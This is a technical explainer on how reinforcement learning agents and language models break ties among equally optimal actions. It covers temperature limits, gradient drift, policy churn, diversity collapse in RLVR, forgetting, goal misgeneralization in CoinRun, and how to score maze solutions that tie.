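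Behind the left door, the agent can press buttons at random, like the reference policy, and incur no penalty. Behind the right door, it has to press green nearly every time, which incurs a penalty of about τ log 2 per step. Discounted back to the choice of door, these penalties total 9τ log 2. This total approaches zero as τ does, but the formula for the policy divides it by τ. At any low temperature, the right door is therefore about 2⁹ = 512 times less likely than the left, and the agent chooses it about once in 513 runs. With γ = 0.99, the ratio would be 2⁹⁹.

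Jhaveri and colleagues avoid this with a method they call the "temperature decoupling gambit". It calculates soft action values at a low temperature σ but chooses actions at a higher temperature τ. As both fall to 0, σ has to fall faster, for example with σ = τ². In the door example, the difference in value is then 6.24σ, and dividing it by τ gives 6.24τ, which does shrink to 0. At τ = 0.01, the agent already chooses the right door 48% of the time.

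Jhaveri and colleagues prove that this method converges to the reference policy restricted to optimal actions. If the reference policy is uniform, the limit is uniform over the optimal actions in each state. On the running grid, this limit would give the route along the bottom and right edges a probability of 1/8, while the usual limit gives it 1/20. They describe these as two notions of diversity. The usual limit spreads actions more evenly on average over the states the agent visits, sometimes by avoiding states with only one optimal action, while this method's limit spreads them evenly within each state.

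The two-temperature limit is easier for a designer to control than the usual limit. Suppose the reference policy on the grid goes up with probability 0.4 and in each other direction with probability 0.2. Every shortest route contains three moves up and three right, so all of them have the same probability under the reference policy. The usual limit therefore remains uniform over these routes, and the designer's preference for "up" has no effect. With two temperatures, the agent goes up with probability 2/3 in every cell where up and right are tied.

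### Returns that keep changing

The two-temperature method also helps programs that learn the whole distribution of returns. Such a program usually copies the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. In the earlier choice between a certain payment of 2 and an equal chance of 0 or 4, the means tie, so a tiny error can switch the program's estimate back and forth between "always 2" and "0 or 4", even though its estimate of the mean hardly changes.

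Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions, the return distributions of the two-temperature policies also converge. In this example, with a uniform reference policy, the limiting distribution gives a return of 2 with probability 1/2 and returns of 0 and 4 with probability 1/4 each.

A test of this used a task with the same payments, in both 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. With two temperatures, the estimates approached the predicted distribution. With one temperature, they approached the return distribution of an optimal policy, but which policy depended on the precision. Rounding matters this much because the policy formula divides errors by the temperature. An error of 10⁻⁷, typical of 32-bit arithmetic, becomes 100 in the exponent when τ is 10⁻⁹, which is enough to determine the choice completely. A higher temperature for choosing actions reduces this effect but does not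 remove it. The proofs also don't establish how low the temperatures have to be for a given accuracy.

### Three actions and no bonus

Without a bonus or penalty, every mixture of tied actions is equally good, and the update rule determines which mixture the program reaches. For example, a single state might have actions a, b and c, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The program stores a number z for each action and converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula, p_a = e^{z_a} / (e^{z_a} + e^{z_b} + e^{z_c}).

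The expected reward is J = p_a + p_b. Its derivative with respect to z_i is p_i(r_i − J), where r_i is the reward for action i. The difference r_i − J is 1 − J = p_c for a and b, and −(1 − p_c) for c.

In plain gradient ascent, each z changes at a rate equal to its slope. The natural policy gradient rescales the slopes so that the size of a step reflects how much the probabilities change. With a single state, the rescaling cancels the factor p_a, so each z changes at a rate equal to the excess reward. We can compare the two methods using exact slopes and very small steps.

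With the natural policy gradient, z_a and z_b both rise at the rate p_c, so the difference between them never changes and a stays twice as likely as b. The difference between z_a and z_c grows at a rate of p_c + (1 − p_c) = 1. After time t, the probabilities are therefore proportional to

0.5e^t, 0.25e^t, 0.25

At t = 0 this gives the starting probabilities, and at t = 5 it gives 0.665, 0.333 and 0.002. As t grows, the probabilities approach 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which is the starting policy restricted to the optimal actions.

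With plain gradient ascent, z_a rises at the rate p_a p_c and z_b at the rate p_b p_c, so

d/dt log(p_a / p_b) = (p_a − p_b) p_c

Action a starts out more likely, so its z rises faster and its lead over b grows. This is a special case of a formula in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026). But the formula alone doesn't show that b disappears, because the drift slows as p_c shrinks and might stop before b is gone.

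The quantities e^{−z_a} and e^{−z_b} fall at the same rate, p_c / (e^{z_a} + e^{z_b} + e^{z_c}), so the difference between them is constant. If each z starts as the logarithm of its action's probability, e^{−z_b} exceeds e^{−z_a} by 4 − 2 = 2. The sum of the three z's is also constant. If z_a levelled off, z_b and z_c would stay bounded too, so p_c would not approach 0 and z_a would keep rising, which is a contradiction. Therefore z_a grows without limit, e^{−z_a} falls to 0, and e^{−z_b} falls only to 2, so z_b approaches −log 2. The probabilities of a, b and c therefore approach 1, 0 and 0.

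| Time | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 39 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 227 | 0.914 | 0.083 | 0.003 |

The drift is slow. In the long run, each halving of the probability of b takes four times as long as the one before. Between times 39 and 227, b becomes half as likely, while the expected reward rises by only about 0.01.

The drift also depends on a and b starting with different probabilities and on the program sometimes taking the suboptimal action c. If a and b start with equal probabilities, exact gradient ascent keeps them equal. If the program never takes c, all the slopes are 0 and the policy doesn't change.

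Sinha and colleagues' theorem covers only plain gradient ascent on softmax probabilities, but their abstract claims that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable with any optimisation algorithm. The natural policy gradient is a counterexample, since it maximises the same expected reward and keeps b at 1/3.

The same drift can affect whole policies. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a program that mixes several fixed policies and learns how much weight to give each. With exact gradient ascent on softmax weights, the weights of suboptimal policies fall to 0. Optimal policies that start with more weight gain weight faster than other optimal policies. On the running grid, a mixture of "right first", "up first" and some poor policy would behave like a, b and c.

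### Head starts that arise during training

The natural policy gradient preserves the ratio between the probabilities of tied actions in a task with a single state, but not necessarily in a longer task. Each update uses the values of actions under the current policy, and two actions that tie under optimal play may have different values while the policy still makes mistakes in later steps of the task.

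In the running grid example, suppose training starts from a policy that picks all four moves with equal probability. At (3,2), "up" is then worth −41.9 and "right" is worth −46.1, because an agent moving at random takes longer on average to reach the goal from the edge cell (4,2) than from (3,3). A single natural gradient step of size 0.1 makes "up" about 1.5 times as likely as "right". The two values become equal as the agent learns an optimal policy, but later updates won't necessarily undo the early preference for "up".

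An earlier theoretical result limits how far such a program can drift. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) studies a simple actor-critic method, in which one part of the program, the actor, holds the policy and another, the critic, estimates action values. The method starts from uniform probabilities and has no entropy bonus or deliberate exploration. When the program stores a separate entry for each state, the actor makes the same updates as the natural policy gradient.

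"Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies" (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky) proves that, with high probability, an actor-critic agent's policy stays throughout training within a fixed KL divergence of the policy that is uniform over optimal actions. For k actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is log k + 1/(1 − γ)². This keeps the agent exploring enough to find an optimal policy, but it does not show that the agent eventually chooses tied actions equally often. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 101, and an agent with a single tied pair could stay within it even if it took one of the two actions with probability below 10⁻⁸⁰.

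### Greedy actions that keep switching

Some learning programs estimate action values and take the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. If a neural network stores the estimates, an update based on a few states also changes the estimates for many others. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this changes the greedy action in two programs that learned to play Atari video games. A single update changed it in about 9% of states in one program and about 6% in the other.

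This is far more than practitioners expected. When Schaul and colleagues asked over 50 of them how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. The switching also continues after performance stops improving. In the game Pong, where the final policy was arguably optimal, about 5% of states still changed their greedy action with each update. Saving the program one update later may therefore produce a visibly different player with the same score.

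Exact ties explain little of this switching. When the researchers gave the programs every available joystick action, including many that had the same effect, the rate of switching hardly changed, and most switches were between actions that were not equivalent. Near ties matter more, since a training method that widens the gaps between action values reduced switching substantially. But small gaps alone are not enough to cause it, because switching also dropped sharply when the researchers froze most of the network and trained only a linear part. They think the most likely cause is deep learning with high-variance updates.

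Switching between nearly tied actions can be useful because it leads a program to try more actions. Many Atari programs learned well without deliberately random moves. When Schaul and colleagues left out random moves and also made the program act on an older copy of the network, which changed much less often, performance collapsed in most games.

Later work has tried to reduce churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a feedback loop in which unintended changes to the estimated values alter the policy, which then affects the next round of value estimates. It proposes ways to limit unintended changes to both the values and the policy.

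### Language models with several correct answers

Language models face exact ties when a question has several correct answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that a model that always gives the same correct answer and one that chooses evenly among all the correct answers are both optimal under this reward.

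A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It makes correct answers more likely, with a larger increase for answers that appear more often in the sample. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares this kind of training with maximum-likelihood training in a case with two equally rewarded actions, whose probabilities are p₁ and p₂. GRPO-style training scales each action's update by its current probability, whereas maximum-likelihood training maximises log p₁ + log p₂, which is highest when both probabilities are 1/2.

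Sampling also gives some answers an advantage when all start out equally likely. If two correct answers are equally likely, a sample of 16 correct answers splits evenly only about one time in five. Lochab and colleagues tested GRPO on a small artificial task with three correct outputs, where they could track every probability. The output that began with the highest probability ended up with nearly all of it. When all outputs began with equal probability, one of the correct ones still took over, but which one was arbitrary. Once an answer becomes rare, it is hard to recover, because the update can't reinforce an answer that isn't sampled. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in a sample of 16.

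Near ties raise a similar problem. *Follow the Winners* (2026) considers two options that both almost always succeed. If their success rates are 0.99 and 0.98, and we try each once and split ties evenly, the better option wins with a probability of only 0.505. The paper concludes that any reinforcement learning algorithm has to break ties when rewards are this close to their maximum, though algorithms differ in how they do it.

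*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces *ModeBench*, a set of tasks for measuring the effect in real language models. Each question has many correct solutions, such as different ways to colour a graph, and a program checks whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents. The researchers measure diversity as the probability that two correct answers to a question represent different solutions. In the three-action example, plain gradient ascent lowers this probability from 0.44 to 0.15 by time 227, while accuracy rises from 75% to over 99%.

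When Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, was trained with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of task, diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the programming tasks, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

Larger commercial models also repeat the same solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but they included an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Many known solutions were still missing after sampling up to 512 answers per problem. These results are weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because d'Aliberti and colleagues could not compare the models with versions from before that training.

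A KL penalty for departing from the original model can slow the loss of diversity. In the three-action example, if the starting policy is the reference, the best regularised policy keeps a twice as likely as b at every temperature. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies this objective and finds that diversity still collapses when training relies on estimated rewards. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity declined continuously without the penalty, and that the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. The trade-off was worthwhile if the original model was already capable, but the penalty could hinder learning if the model was weak.

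An entropy bonus would favour an even spread over correct answers. Lochab and colleagues state that this even spread is the unique optimum at any sufficiently low temperature. Strictly, this holds only in the limit as the temperature approaches zero, because at a positive temperature the optimum also gives incorrect answers a small probability, as in the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Their method instead penalises unevenness only among the correct answers. On five sets of mathematics problems, it raised the chance of finding a correct answer in 64 attempts by up to ten percentage points, with similar accuracy on a single attempt.

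Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by its estimated probability, so that common outcomes no longer get larger updates. In theory, the probabilities then become proportional to the rewards, which gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the three-action example. But the resulting policy is not optimal when rewards differ. Outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.5 would get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, whereas an optimal policy would always choose the first.

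One experiment used a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, where an agent could only increase one coordinate at a time or stop. GRPO concentrated on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the proposed method covered all four. A bonus for random moves doesn't guarantee an even spread over end points, because more routes lead to some than to others. From (0,0), for example, two sequences of moves lead to (1,1) and 924 lead to (6,6).

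D'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and store one example of each correct solution that the model finds during training. The model then trains equally on all the stored solutions, however often it found each one. In tests with three small models, this increased accuracy and diversity compared with the same training without the stored examples. The method can preserve only solutions that the model has found at least once.

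## Policies that tie in training and differ in new situations

Two policies can earn exactly the same return in every training situation and very different returns elsewhere. Let T be a set of training situations, which may differ in start state, layout or goal. Policies π and π′ tie on T if

V^π(i) = V^π′(i) for every situation i in T

where V^π(i) is the expected return of π in situation i. This condition implies nothing about situations outside T.

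On the running grid, suppose the agent always starts in (1,1) during training. A deterministic policy earns −6 from there if it follows one of the 20 shortest routes. Each route passes through six cells before the goal, and the policy can take any of the four actions in the other nine. That gives 20 × 4⁹ = 5,242,880 deterministic policies that tie for best from this start, but only 512 of them are optimal from every cell.

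Suppose we move the start to the top-left corner, where the best return is −3, obtained by going right three times. Of the tied policies that follow the bottom row and the right edge from the old start, only 1 in 64 takes this path from the new one. The rest take longer or never reach the goal.

The way a program is trained affects which of these policies it learns. If it begins training with random moves, it will reach the top-left corner in some early runs and can learn what to do there. A program that copies a recording of a single route gets no information about that corner.

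### What a controller learns from its early mistakes

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied how much this early wandering matters in a standard engineering problem. The state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and a controller K applies the control u = Kx at every step. The next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu = (A + BK)x

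The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states over a run of H steps, with no penalty on the control. The best controller K therefore sends the state to zero in one step. If training uses only a few start states, minimizing the training cost requires the next state, (A + BK)x, to be zero only when x is one of those start states. Infinitely many controllers achieve this unless the training states span the state space.

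Suppose the state is a pair of numbers and training always starts from (1, 0). The training cost determines what the best controllers do in (1, 0) but not in (0, 1). Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient, starting from the controller K = 0, learns only about directions that the system visits during training.

Suppose first that the state doesn't change when the controller does nothing. When B is the identity matrix, training from (1, 0) then never visits any other direction. The learned controller does nothing at (0, 1), so a run that starts there stays there.

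Now suppose the system swaps the two numbers at every step. An untrained controller lets the state alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so training covers both. With H = 10 and the learning rate used in the proof, the learned controller shrinks (0, 1) to one-sixth of its length in one step and to zero in the next. The longer the runs in training, the closer the state is to zero after the first step.

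This differs from a well-known result for linear regression, where gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here, the smallest controller with the lowest training cost does nothing in untrained directions, but training on the swapping system doesn't converge to that controller.

Razin and colleagues prove only that, for randomly generated systems, the first update improves performance in untrained directions on average. In experiments, they trained neural networks to control a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadcopter. Both fall when the controller does nothing, so early training covers low positions, and the trained controllers worked almost perfectly from new starting positions below those used in training. The researchers also deliberately trained controllers that did well from the training positions but badly from the new ones,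 so good training performance alone did not guarantee success from new positions.

### RL's Razor

A language model that learns a new task can also end up with any of several policies that tie on that task but differ on older ones. Training on a new task often makes a model worse at things it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce answers from a dataset. Their "razor" is the principle that, among the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning is biased toward those closest in KL divergence to the original model.

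The experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, trained on picking up a can in simulation. In the reinforcement learning runs, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Forgetting was measured by testing the language models on six benchmarks of existing abilities, such as programming and general knowledge, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

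As the models improved on the new task through reinforcement learning, their scores on the older tasks hardly changed. SFT also improved scores on the new task, but with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task with many equally correct answers. A network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so every way of dividing the probability among them earns full reward. The researchers first trained the network on this task together with recognising clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and tracked how much it forgot about clothing.

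One version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label with the right parity, so the network could keep spreading its answers across those labels as before.

Forgetting depended closely on KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π on the new task. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and reinforcement learning and both versions of SFT fell on the same curve. Measures of how much the weights changed predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, the fit with KL divergence was weaker (R² = 0.71).

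If the divergence is what matters, SFT with the right labels should do at least as well as reinforcement learning. To test this, the researchers considered only label distributions that are always correct and, for each image, calculated the one closest to the original model's, which they called the "oracle". The calculation removes the wrong labels and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For example, if the original model gives the five even labels probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, we divide each by their total of 0.9. A network trained on labels drawn from the oracle forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

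A further comparison used the chemistry questions and four training methods. Two were on-policy, meaning the model learned from answers it had just generated, and two used answers from elsewhere. One method of each kind also used incorrect answers. With both on-policy methods, the model forgot less and stayed closer to the original model, whether or not it learned from incorrect answers.

### Testing the theorem on three actions

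Shenfeld and colleagues support the razor with a theorem about a single choice among finitely many answers, each with a reward of 0 or 1. They claim that policy gradient converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) among those the model can represent. The forgetting curve uses the opposite direction of KL divergence, but the theorem's direction predicted forgetting on the digits nearly as well (R² = 0.93).

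The proof treats learning as a repeated pair of steps:

1. Remove the wrong answers from the current policy and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The result, q, is the closest distribution to the current policy that is always correct.
2. Replace the current policy with the representable policy that fits q best.

The detailed version assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, a class that includes softmax policies, and that they give every answer a positive probability. It also assumes that at least one representable policy is optimal, and that the second step is either exact every time or has errors with a finite sum.

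Taken literally, these assumptions conflict. If every answer has a positive probability, then wrong answers do too, so no policy the model can represent is optimal. We can fix this by including policies that the model approaches only in the limit.

We can test the theorem on the previous section's three-action example, where only c is wrong and a, b and c start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first step gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the second step is exact, the program reaches this policy after one update and stays there. But plain gradient ascent on softmax probabilities ends up choosing only a, as we saw. The table compares these final policies with the result of supervised training on b alone.

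| Training method | Final a, b, c | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact two-step updates | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.29 |
| Natural policy gradient | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.29 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| SFT with b as the only label | 0, 1, 0 | 1.39 |

Plain gradient ascent misses the closest optimum because it never completes the second step. It moves a little way towards q, then calculates a new q from the changed policy. By then a has gained relative to b, so the new q gives more weight to a. The theorem's allowance for errors does not cover this case because, with a constant step size, the errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t and their sum grows without limit.

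Even a finite sum of errors is not enough. Suppose the first update gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and every later update is exact. The total error is only 0.28, but the program ends at 8/9, 1/9 and 0. The part of the theorem that allows for errors is therefore false as stated, but the part about exact updates holds in this example.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form an exponential family, and that this may prevent exact convergence to the closest policy. They present the theorem as explaining a bias in practical algorithms. The example is compatible with a weaker bias of this kind. Plain gradient ascent ends closer to the start than SFT with b as the only label, and it drifts towards a slowly, so training that stops early may still be fairly close to the nearest optimum. But SFT with a as the only label would end in the same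 place as plain gradient ascent, so reinforcement learning doesn't always end closer to the start than SFT.

### Does a small KL divergence prevent forgetting?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. After SFT on the knowledge questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 percentage points on them but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks.

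Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases. Models trained with a simpler policy gradient method also forgot little but learned the new tasks less well. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main cause of the difference, in agreement with Shenfeld and colleagues.

In one of their comparisons, "Self-SFT", the original model answers each question five times, and the researchers train it on the correct answers. These answers come from nearly the same distribution as the oracle's labels, since both methods start from the original model and discard wrong answers. Yet Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B learned the knowledge questions this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO.

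The trained model had also moved far from the original, with an estimated KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. It had therefore not reproduced the distribution its training data came from. This is probably because a few long answers per question are a poor sample of everything the model might write, so training made those particular answers much more likely. In the digit experiment, by contrast, the network had only ten possible labels to learn. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the questions avoided most of the forgetting.

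Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across two small models. Pooling the tasks may have weakened the correlation, because the divergence reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles but never exceeded 61 on the other two tasks. But pooling cannot explain every exception. When Llama 3.2 1B learned the knowledge questions from a larger model's answers, the divergence was 48.4 and the model lost 28.9 points on other tasks. The divergence was higher than with Self-SFT, but the model forgot less.

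*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports mixed evidence. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, with only six data points per comparison. KL divergence predicts forgetting well on the digits, but these results make it doubtful that a single law covers language models.

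Reinforcement learning does not always protect old abilities either. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the model began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything it already did. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning can leave old behaviour almost untouched, but the training target in that proof explicitly includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that comparisons of forgetting depend on the training targets as well as the training methods.

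### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of a tie in training. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the only reward was 10 points for reaching it. "Reach the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same return on every training level.

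The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was wrong.

The success rate alone can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent might have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding hazards.

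The agent might have learned to head for the wall, rather than to go right or to reach the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. The agent kept running through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, yet the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had thus learned different stand-ins for the coin.

Policies that tie in training can also differ when the goal's appearance changes. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward didn't favour colour over shape, so something else about the program or the images must have caused the preference.

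A few informative levels can be enough to break the tie. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it in new places. If an agent that ignores the coin still reaches it in about 55% of those levels, it loses less than 1% of the available training reward, so quite a small difference in reward changed the agents' behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

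A small difference in training return does not always break a tie between policies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for a stand-in goal, such as "go to the corner", falls short on the true goal. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and that training stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best average return. A policy that always pursues the stand-in loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. If every level after training is distinguishing, the same policy could fall more than 0.5 short of the best average return.

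Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return, a shortfall called regret. For example, if the agent ignores the cheese in a maze, the training program moves the cheese away from its usual corner. They prove that a policy within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within 0.01 of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on a fixed mix of levels, but they sometimes failed. The approach also needs training levels that distinguish the tied policies and a correct reward in those levels. If the coin is on the right in every level the designer can generate, the tie remains.

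### What a moved coin reveals about an agent's aim

A perfect score on the original CoinRun levels fits "reach the coin" and "go right" equally well. It rules out aims that would have failed in training, such as "stay on the left", but doesn't show which of the remaining aims best describes the agent. Knowing that the designer rewarded only the coin doesn't help either, because going right would have earned the same rewards.

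Moving the coin distinguishes between these two descriptions, and letting the character pass through the wall distinguishes "go right" from "go to the wall". Each test can only rule out aims that predict something different from what the agent does. After both tests, "go right" describes the agent's behavior in these levels well, but the program may not represent this as a goal internally. The disagreement between the policy and the critic is also a reason not to assume that the program has a single goal.

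The training method can also provide evidence about how a policy will behave in new situations. If a controller's early runs never left one line of states, we have reason to doubt its behaviour elsewhere, even if it performs optimally in training. A test on new levels is more direct, but success in it has the same limits as success in training. An agent that finds yellow coins anywhere in a level passes a test that the "go right" policy fails, but it might still ignore a red coin.

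## Predicting which of several equal paths an agent will take

On the original CoinRun levels, an observer could not tell which goal best described the agent. But even an observer who knows the goal may be unable to predict the route. Suppose someone who knows the layout and rewards of the running grid argues as follows:

1. The agent earns the highest return by reaching the top-right corner in as few steps as possible.
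2. The agent is optimal.
3. Therefore, we can work out the best route and predict that the agent will take it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because "the best route" implies that there is only one, and here 20 routes are equally good. To predict which one the agent will take, we also need a premise about how it breaks ties, such as "it goes right whenever 'right' and 'up' tie". We can't derive that premise from the reward function or from a proof that the agent is optimal.

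The first two premises do justify weaker predictions. The agent will reach the goal in six steps and will never go left or down. Once it reaches the top row or the last column, every remaining move is certain. But the probability that it passes through (2,2) depends on the tie-breaking rule. It is 60% if the agent chooses uniformly among the optimal paths, 50% if it chooses uniformly among the optimal actions at each step, and 0% if it always prefers "right".

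### How much uncertainty the ties leave

The observer's uncertainty about a choice between n equally likely options is log₂ n bits. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves, which gives 12 bits. Only 20 of them are optimal, so knowing that the agent is optimal leaves at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits.

If the agent is uniform over paths, all 4.32 bits remain, and the best single guess of the whole route is right 5% of the time. If the agent is uniform over actions, the routes have unequal probabilities, as the section on learning algorithms explained. The two routes along the edges have a probability of 1/8 each, six others have 1/16, and the remaining twelve have 1/32. Guessing one of the edge routes is right 12.5% of the time. Each coin toss adds one bit, and the agent tosses three, four or five coins depending on the route, so the average uncertainty is

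2/8 × 3 + 6/16 × 4 + 12/32 × 5 = 4.125 bits

A cleverer observer can't reduce these figures without learning more about how the agent makes its random choices. By contrast, an observer who knows the agent follows a fixed-order rule, but not which one, has only one bit of uncertainty and guesses the route correctly half the time.

Predicting one move at a time is much easier than predicting the whole route. If the agent is uniform over actions, an observer who sees each move before guessing the next gets, on average, half of the 4.125 tied moves and all 1.875 forced moves right, or 3.94 out of six. If the agent is uniform over paths, the best guess is always the direction with more moves left, and it is right for an average of 4.1 moves out of six. An observer of this second agent could therefore report an accuracy of either 68% per move or 5% per route.

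### Scoring when several answers are right

The same problem affects tests of maze-solving programs. A test that stores one shortest path per maze and gives credit only for an exact match marks every other shortest path wrong. On the running grid, an agent that chooses uniformly among the shortest paths would score 5%. An agent that always goes up first would score 0% if the stored path went right first, although it earns the maximum return every time.

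Scoring against a single stored path can account for a large share of a model's apparent errors. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) describes small neural networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly adjusting an internal state to lower a learned score. On Maze-Hard, a benchmark of 30-by-30 mazes with one stored shortest path each, the model scores 87.4% by exact match but 94.07% if any shortest path counts, so about half of the answers marked wrong were correct. That gap is about three times the model's lead over the 85.3% published for an earlier network, the Tiny Recursive Model. We can't tell from the exact-match scores alone whether the newer model is better at finding short paths or at matching the stored ones.

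The maze tests in *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) avoid this problem by counting any shortest path as correct.

One way to check a proposed path is to compare it with a stored list of all the shortest paths, but there may be too many to store. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which tests whether models can solve mazes from images, accepts any path on a list of up to 50. An open 5-by-5 grid has 70 shortest paths between opposite corners. Walls usually reduce the number, but a program doesn't need a list if it checks that the proposed moves reach the goal without crossing a wall and that there are as many of them as in a shortest path.

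If slightly longer paths deserve partial credit, the score can depend on cost. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, use a measure called Success Weighted by Cost. For each task, an invalid plan scores 0 and a valid one scores

l* / max(l, l*)

where l is the cost of the plan and l* is the lowest possible cost. All 20 shortest routes on the running grid score 1, and an eight-step route scores 6/8 = 0.75.

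Validity and cost measure whether a program can solve a maze, but not how well an observer predicts which solution a particular agent will choose. To measure that, the observer should assign a probability to every route, and we can score the prediction by −log₂ p, where p is the probability assigned to the route the agent takes. Lower scores are better. The table shows the average score on the running grid for three predictions and three kinds of agent.

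| Prediction | Agent uniform over paths | Agent uniform over actions | Agent goes right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over paths | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| Uniform over actions | 4.50 | 4.125 | 3 |
| Right first, with certainty | infinite | infinite | 0 |

Mistaking one random agent for the other adds less than 0.2 bits to the score, while a prediction made with certainty from the wrong tie-breaking rule gets an infinite score the first time it fails. Assigning equal probability to every optimal path scores 4.32 bits against any optimal agent, and no other prediction has a lower worst-case score. The uniform prediction is therefore a reasonable default for an observer who knows nothing about how the agent breaks ties.

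### Maze solvers that learn the tie-breaking rule

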